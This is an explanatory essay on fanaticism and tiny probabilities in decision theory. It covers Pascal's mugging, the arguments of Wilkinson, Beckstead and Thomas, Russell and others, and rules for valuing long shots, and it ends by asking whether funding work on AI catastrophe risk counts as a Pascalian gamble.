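In Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging" (2009), which builds on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, a stranger asks you for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return. You are almost sure he is lying. But if you would pay that amount for one extra happy day, then by expected value you should pay him unless the chance that he is telling the truth is below 1 in 10¹⁸. If you think the chance is lower than that, he can promise more days.

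Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives an exact definition of the view that these cases illustrate:

For any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, some finite value *V* is large enough that a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

A fanatic can turn down a particular mugger whose promise is too small for its probability, as long as there is some larger promise they would accept. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is a fanatic, because there is always a *V* greater than *v*/*ε*. For example, a one in a trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ lives would be better than saving a million lives for certain.

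### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Rejecting fanaticism, though appealing, has unwelcome consequences, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999. He then offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

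| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,301 | 10²³⁰¹ | 10% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After about 6,900 trades, each of which looks excellent, a guaranteed benefit has become a one-in-a-thousand chance, and after 50,000 the person will almost certainly die that night.

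The particular numbers don't matter, because the argument is general:

1. Start with some good for certain.
2. Assume that a large enough increase in the good always makes up for a very slight fall in its chance. There is then always another trade that improves on the last.
3. Enough of these trades bring the chance as close to zero as anyone likes.
4. Assume that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The final ticket is then better than the original one.

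Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must therefore have at least one of these features:

- It is *reckless*, which means that it accepts the conclusion. For any sure good and any chance above zero, some finite prize at that chance is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It is *timid*, which means that it rejects step 2. At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in the chance.
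- It is *non-transitive*, which means that it rejects step 4.

Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, accept the last of these. However, a person who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the last, can pay the devil a little for every swap and end up with the first ticket again.

Timidity is less sensible than it sounds. Suppose a timid person has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and thinks a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Beckstead and Thomas offer them a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This seems much better. The next gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 998. After a thousand such steps, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. The timid person has to reject this final gamble, so at some step they must give up a tenfold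 increase in lives saved to save one more life in a case 99 times less likely.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person thinks that a St Petersburg game with lives as prizes is better than any prize it could yield. In the guide *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen shows how this can cost them money. Suppose they hold a ticket for a better version of the game, in which every prize is one life larger. Once they learn which prize they have won, they will pay $100 to swap it for a ticket to the ordinary game, whatever the prize is. They can foresee this, and they prefer the better ticket to the ordinary one, so they pay $50 beforehand to prevent themselves from swapping. They have paid $50 to keep a ticket they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

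A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, yet spending almost everything they have looking for it instead of building a utopia. In practice the advice might be less odd today, because protecting civilisation is a good way to pursue either goal, but the reasons would still be odd. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value.

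### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

One of Wilkinson's arguments is about scale. Suppose you have to choose between saving one life for certain and a 90% chance of saving two. If both numbers of lives doubled, your choice should presumably stay the same. Wilkinson proves that someone who rejects fanaticism can keep this rule only if, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, they judge that no good at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial good at the higher one.

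Wilkinson's strongest arguments are about events nobody can now affect. They are based on the Egyptology objection, which philosophers first used against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether you should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has a similar problem.

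The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Hardly anyone thinks a dominated option could be better.

Kosonen's guide has a simple version of the argument. In an invented example, a safe option saves one life for certain, and a risky one has a 2% chance of saving 99. A distant planet that neither option affects has a 2% chance of being empty and a 1% chance of each population from 1 to 98. The planet is empty in exactly the cases where the risky option would succeed. The table shows the chance of each total number of people across both places.

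| Total lives | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The risky option moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it dominates. If the distant planet is irrelevant to the choice, the risky option must also be better when we ignore the planet. The same construction works for any chance, even one in a billion, as long as the prize is large enough. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and ignores what they can't affect must also accept fanaticism.

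Wilkinson's own version uses independent uncertainty about the value of past events, with fat tails in both directions, so it doesn't need the coincidence between the planet and the gamble. His "Indology objection" concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. While you are uncertain how well life went there, stochastic dominance can make the risky option better. If you reject fanaticism and spent years learning the exact answer, you would no longer think the risky option better. You know this in advance, whatever the research might find, but you still have to prefer the risky option today. Wilkinson considers this even more absurd than fanaticism.

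### Russell's criticism

Russell replies that the general principles behind these arguments lead to contradictions of their own. One of them is separability, the principle that events you can't affect are irrelevant to your choice. He tests it with a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and a worse game that has the same chances but creates one fewer life in each case. Separability implies that two copies of the better game, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than two copies of the worse one.

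One extra coin can link the games. If it lands heads, the worse game here creates one life, and the worse game in the distant galaxy creates twice the better game's result minus one. If it lands tails, the two worse games swap roles. Each worse game still has the same chances as before of creating 1, 3, 7 and so on. When the better game creates 8 lives, the two worse games create 1 and 15, a total of 16, the same as two copies of the better game. The totals always match, so two worse games are exactly as good as two better ones if the number of lives is all that matters. In that case, separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true.

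The Indology objection is no stronger. It assumes that one option can't be better than another now if you know you won't think so after learning more. Russell shows that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. The fanatic with the St Petersburg ticket violates the principle because they prefer the better ticket now but will want to swap it whatever it wins.

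A defender can restrict separability to gambles with a finite number of possible results, which removes the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts there is a good reason for this restriction, because distant galaxies seem just as irrelevant when the number of results is infinite. Wilkinson has since defended a different restriction, to gambles that are independent of what happens far away. According to Kosonen's guide, this also avoids the contradiction. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. That uncertainty seems right, because these arguments make fanaticism much harder to dismiss but rest on intuitions that fail in closely related cases.

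### Ignoring small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea.

Monton's reason is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble until the results average out, but someone taking a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 80 years would have only about a 3% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson answers that this may be a good reason in private life but is weaker in ethics, where many people make choices that affect the same world.

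Smith argues that people can't calculate exactly, so a reasonable rule has to allow a margin of error around zero probability. Wilkinson replies that the margin would need its own margin. If people may ignore chances below one in a million, they may also ignore chances slightly above that, and by repeating the argument they may ignore any chance at all.

A more practical problem is that the rule depends on how people group outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal explosion this year. The risk is above the threshold, so the owner has to consider it. But the chance of an explosion on any particular day is about 1 in 36 million, so an owner who listed the days separately could ignore all of them.

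The same thing happens with separate risks. Suppose a country faces a million independent dangers, each with a chance just under one in a million. Officials who consider them one at a time will ignore them all, even though there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen. Considering the dangers together solves this, but somebody then has to decide which ones to group. The group could cover the dangers of one ministry, one country or all of history.

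Beckstead and Thomas fix the rule with tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, up to a fixed probability, except to break ties. It gives the same answer however finely someone divides the outcomes. For example, splitting an explosion into a separate outcome for each day it could happen doesn't change its place in the ranking, because it is equally bad on any day.

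The repaired rule still behaves strangely near the threshold. Under it, a chance slightly below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance slightly above the threshold of creating one. The rule also still favors some long shots. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 counts in full, so a large enough prize at that chance is better than any given sure good. According to Kosonen's thesis, people who discount small probabilities can also be led through a series of choices that leaves them with a sure loss.

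### Putting a limit on value

The other traditional answer is that value, or at least the utility that a rational person maximises, has an upper limit. Weitzman's finite value for survival was one. This position is respectable in decision theory because the standard axioms used to derive expected utility already require such a limit.

Suppose the utility of a world with *n* billion good lives is *n*/(*n* + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. In an empty world, a one in a million chance of creating any number of good lives is then worth less than one millionth. Creating 11,000 good lives for certain is worth slightly more than one millionth, so it is better than the gamble however many lives the gamble offers. Pascal's mugger therefore gains almost nothing by adding more lives to an already enormous promise.

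The drawback is that each life matters less when there are already many others. In an empty world, ten billion good lives add 0.5 to the total. In a world that already has a trillion, they add about 0.0001, roughly 5,000 times less. As in the Egyptology objection, the value of saving everyone on Earth would therefore depend on how many people live in distant galaxies or lived long ago.

Near the limit, people also become absurdly cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives you ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close to the maximum, you have to refuse an offer to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one extra second of misery on tails.

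A limit doesn't remove every strange long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't rule out that their ancestors falsified the records. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the limit and further benefits barely count. The citizens might have to give up a benefit for everyone alive to help a few people in the very unlikely case that the records are false.

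A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because it implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, more of it hardly matters.

Even a small doubt that value has a limit can make you act as a fanatic. Suppose you are 99% confident that it has one, and you handle moral uncertainty as you would any other, by weighting each theory by its probability. If the prize is large enough, the 1% you give to the unlimited theory will determine your choice. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty. One alternative is to act on whichever theory you find most likely.

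### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney has proposed a less demanding theory, in which rationality only requires people to avoid stochastically dominated options. Considered alone, neither saving one life for certain nor a 2% chance of saving 99 dominates the other, so either choice is permissible.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes this rule less permissive than it sounds. As in the example of the distant planet, enough background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value dominate. Tarsney argues that people do have a lot of background uncertainty, because the total value of the universe depends on the number of inhabited planets, which nobody knows. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney concludes that people often have to take gambles whose chance of success is as low as one in a billion, and perhaps much lower.

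Dominance arises less easily when the chance is extremely small and the prize extremely large. People would therefore have to follow expected value in most ordinary decisions but could often refuse the mugger. One advantage over a fixed threshold is that evidence about the universe determines the dividing line, so nobody has to choose it. But a person's duties on Earth would then depend on their uncertainty about aliens, which anyone who finds the Egyptology objection convincing will dislike.

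### Doubting larger promises more

Perhaps the mistake in Pascal's mugging is to keep the probability fixed while the promise grows. Suppose a stranger promises to save a thousand lives, and you think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. If you make that chance ten times smaller whenever the promise is ten times larger, every promise has an expected value of a millionth of a life, and he gains nothing by promising more.

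There are good reasons to do something like this. A liar can name a bigger number just as easily as a smaller one. The economist Robin Hanson also pointed out that if the fates of *n* people depend on one person, only about one in *n* people can be in that position, so you should start out doubting that you are.

The penalty has to grow somewhat faster than the stakes. If it grows only in proportion to them, each tenfold range of stakes adds the same amount to the expected value, and the total over all the promises that might be true is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

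Yudkowsky has objected that such penalties can be too strong for any evidence to overcome. If you start with a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance that 10⁸⁰ lives depend on you, then to believe it you need evidence that is at least 10⁸⁰ times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. No human experience is that reliable, because the chance that you are hallucinating is far greater than 1 in 10⁸⁰. You would have to keep doubting the stranger even if he performed miracles on request. You might also have to doubt ordinary astronomy, if it implied that humanity could one day settle a large part of the universe and that people alive now could prevent it.

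A milder penalty is reasonable for claims that rest on somebody's word. But it only affects the probability a person should start with. Fanaticism is a problem about what to do once the probability is settled, so the penalty doesn't solve it.

### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

Critics sometimes compare concern about AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging. The usual answer is that the probabilities are far too high for the comparison to hold. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and even the XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction. If these estimates are roughly right, the danger itself is too probable to count as Pascal's mugging. People insure their houses against less likely events, and a river town with a 1% yearly risk of flooding can justify building a wall without a philosophical theory.

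The criticism is stronger when it is about what any one person can do. Russell describes the real choice as whether to spend money on preventing what could be thousands of cases of malaria or on very slightly reducing the risk from AI, pandemics or climate change. In the office's invented figures, a $1 billion programme has a 1 in 4,650 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $1 million grant has a chance of about 1 in 4.7 million, and a $2,000 donation about 1 in 2.3 billion.

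The table shows how each rule would treat these chances, with one in a million as the threshold where a rule needs one.

| Rule | Does the mugger get paid? | Does the programme's effect count? | Does a $2,000 donation's effect count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no limit | Yes, if he promises enough | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore small chances of making a difference | No | Yes | No |
| Ignore the best and worst outcomes (tail discounting) | No | Yes | Yes |
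| Bounded utility | No, if the limit is low enough | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic dominance only | Often optional | Yes, with enough background uncertainty | Unclear |

Tail discounting still counts the donation's benefit, because the catastrophe is too likely for the rule to ignore. The office puts its probability at about 3% with or without the donation, so any reduction counts in full. Ignoring tiny changes in probability would be a mistake, because they add up. A person who always accepted a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe in return for a day's holiday would face certain catastrophe after a thousand such choices.

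Ignoring small chances of making a difference is subject to the grouping problem. Half a million donations of $2,000 would pay for the whole programme. If every donor decides that their own donation is too unlikely to matter, nobody funds it, although they may all agree that it is worth funding. Similarly, one vote almost never decides a national election, but few people regard voting as a Pascalian gamble.

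Paying muggers doesn't add up in this way. If half a million people each paid one, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would be hardly higher than if one person paid, because nearly all of it depends on whether such magic exists. The same test applies to work on AI risk. If there is only a 10% chance that any safety research can help, no number of grants can raise the chance of success above 10%. But 10% is still an ordinary probability, so adding a small share of it is an ordinary contribution, unlike paying a mugger.

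A more serious difficulty is that a donor may not know whether a grant helps at all. Safety research could speed up the development of dangerous systems or make companies overconfident. If the harm is as likely as the benefit, the two cancel, as they do for a dropped pencil. A donor choosing among small research projects often has even less evidence about whether a grant helps than the office has about its programme.

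The stakes can also make the case for AI work Pascalian. Wilkinson's example assumes that $2,000 spent on bednets saves one life from malaria. By the office's figures, the same donation to its programme averts 0.34 expected deaths, so a donor who counts only people alive now should buy the nets. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the donation averts 3.4 expected deaths and is better than the nets. Neither conclusion requires fanaticism, and better evidence about the programme could reverse either.

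If extinction would also prevent 10²³ future lives, the donation saves about 43 trillion lives in expectation. The programme could then be a trillion times less effective than the office thinks and still be better than the nets. A donor who maximises expected value would therefore have almost no reason to check whether the programme works, as long as they think it is slightly more likely to help than to harm.
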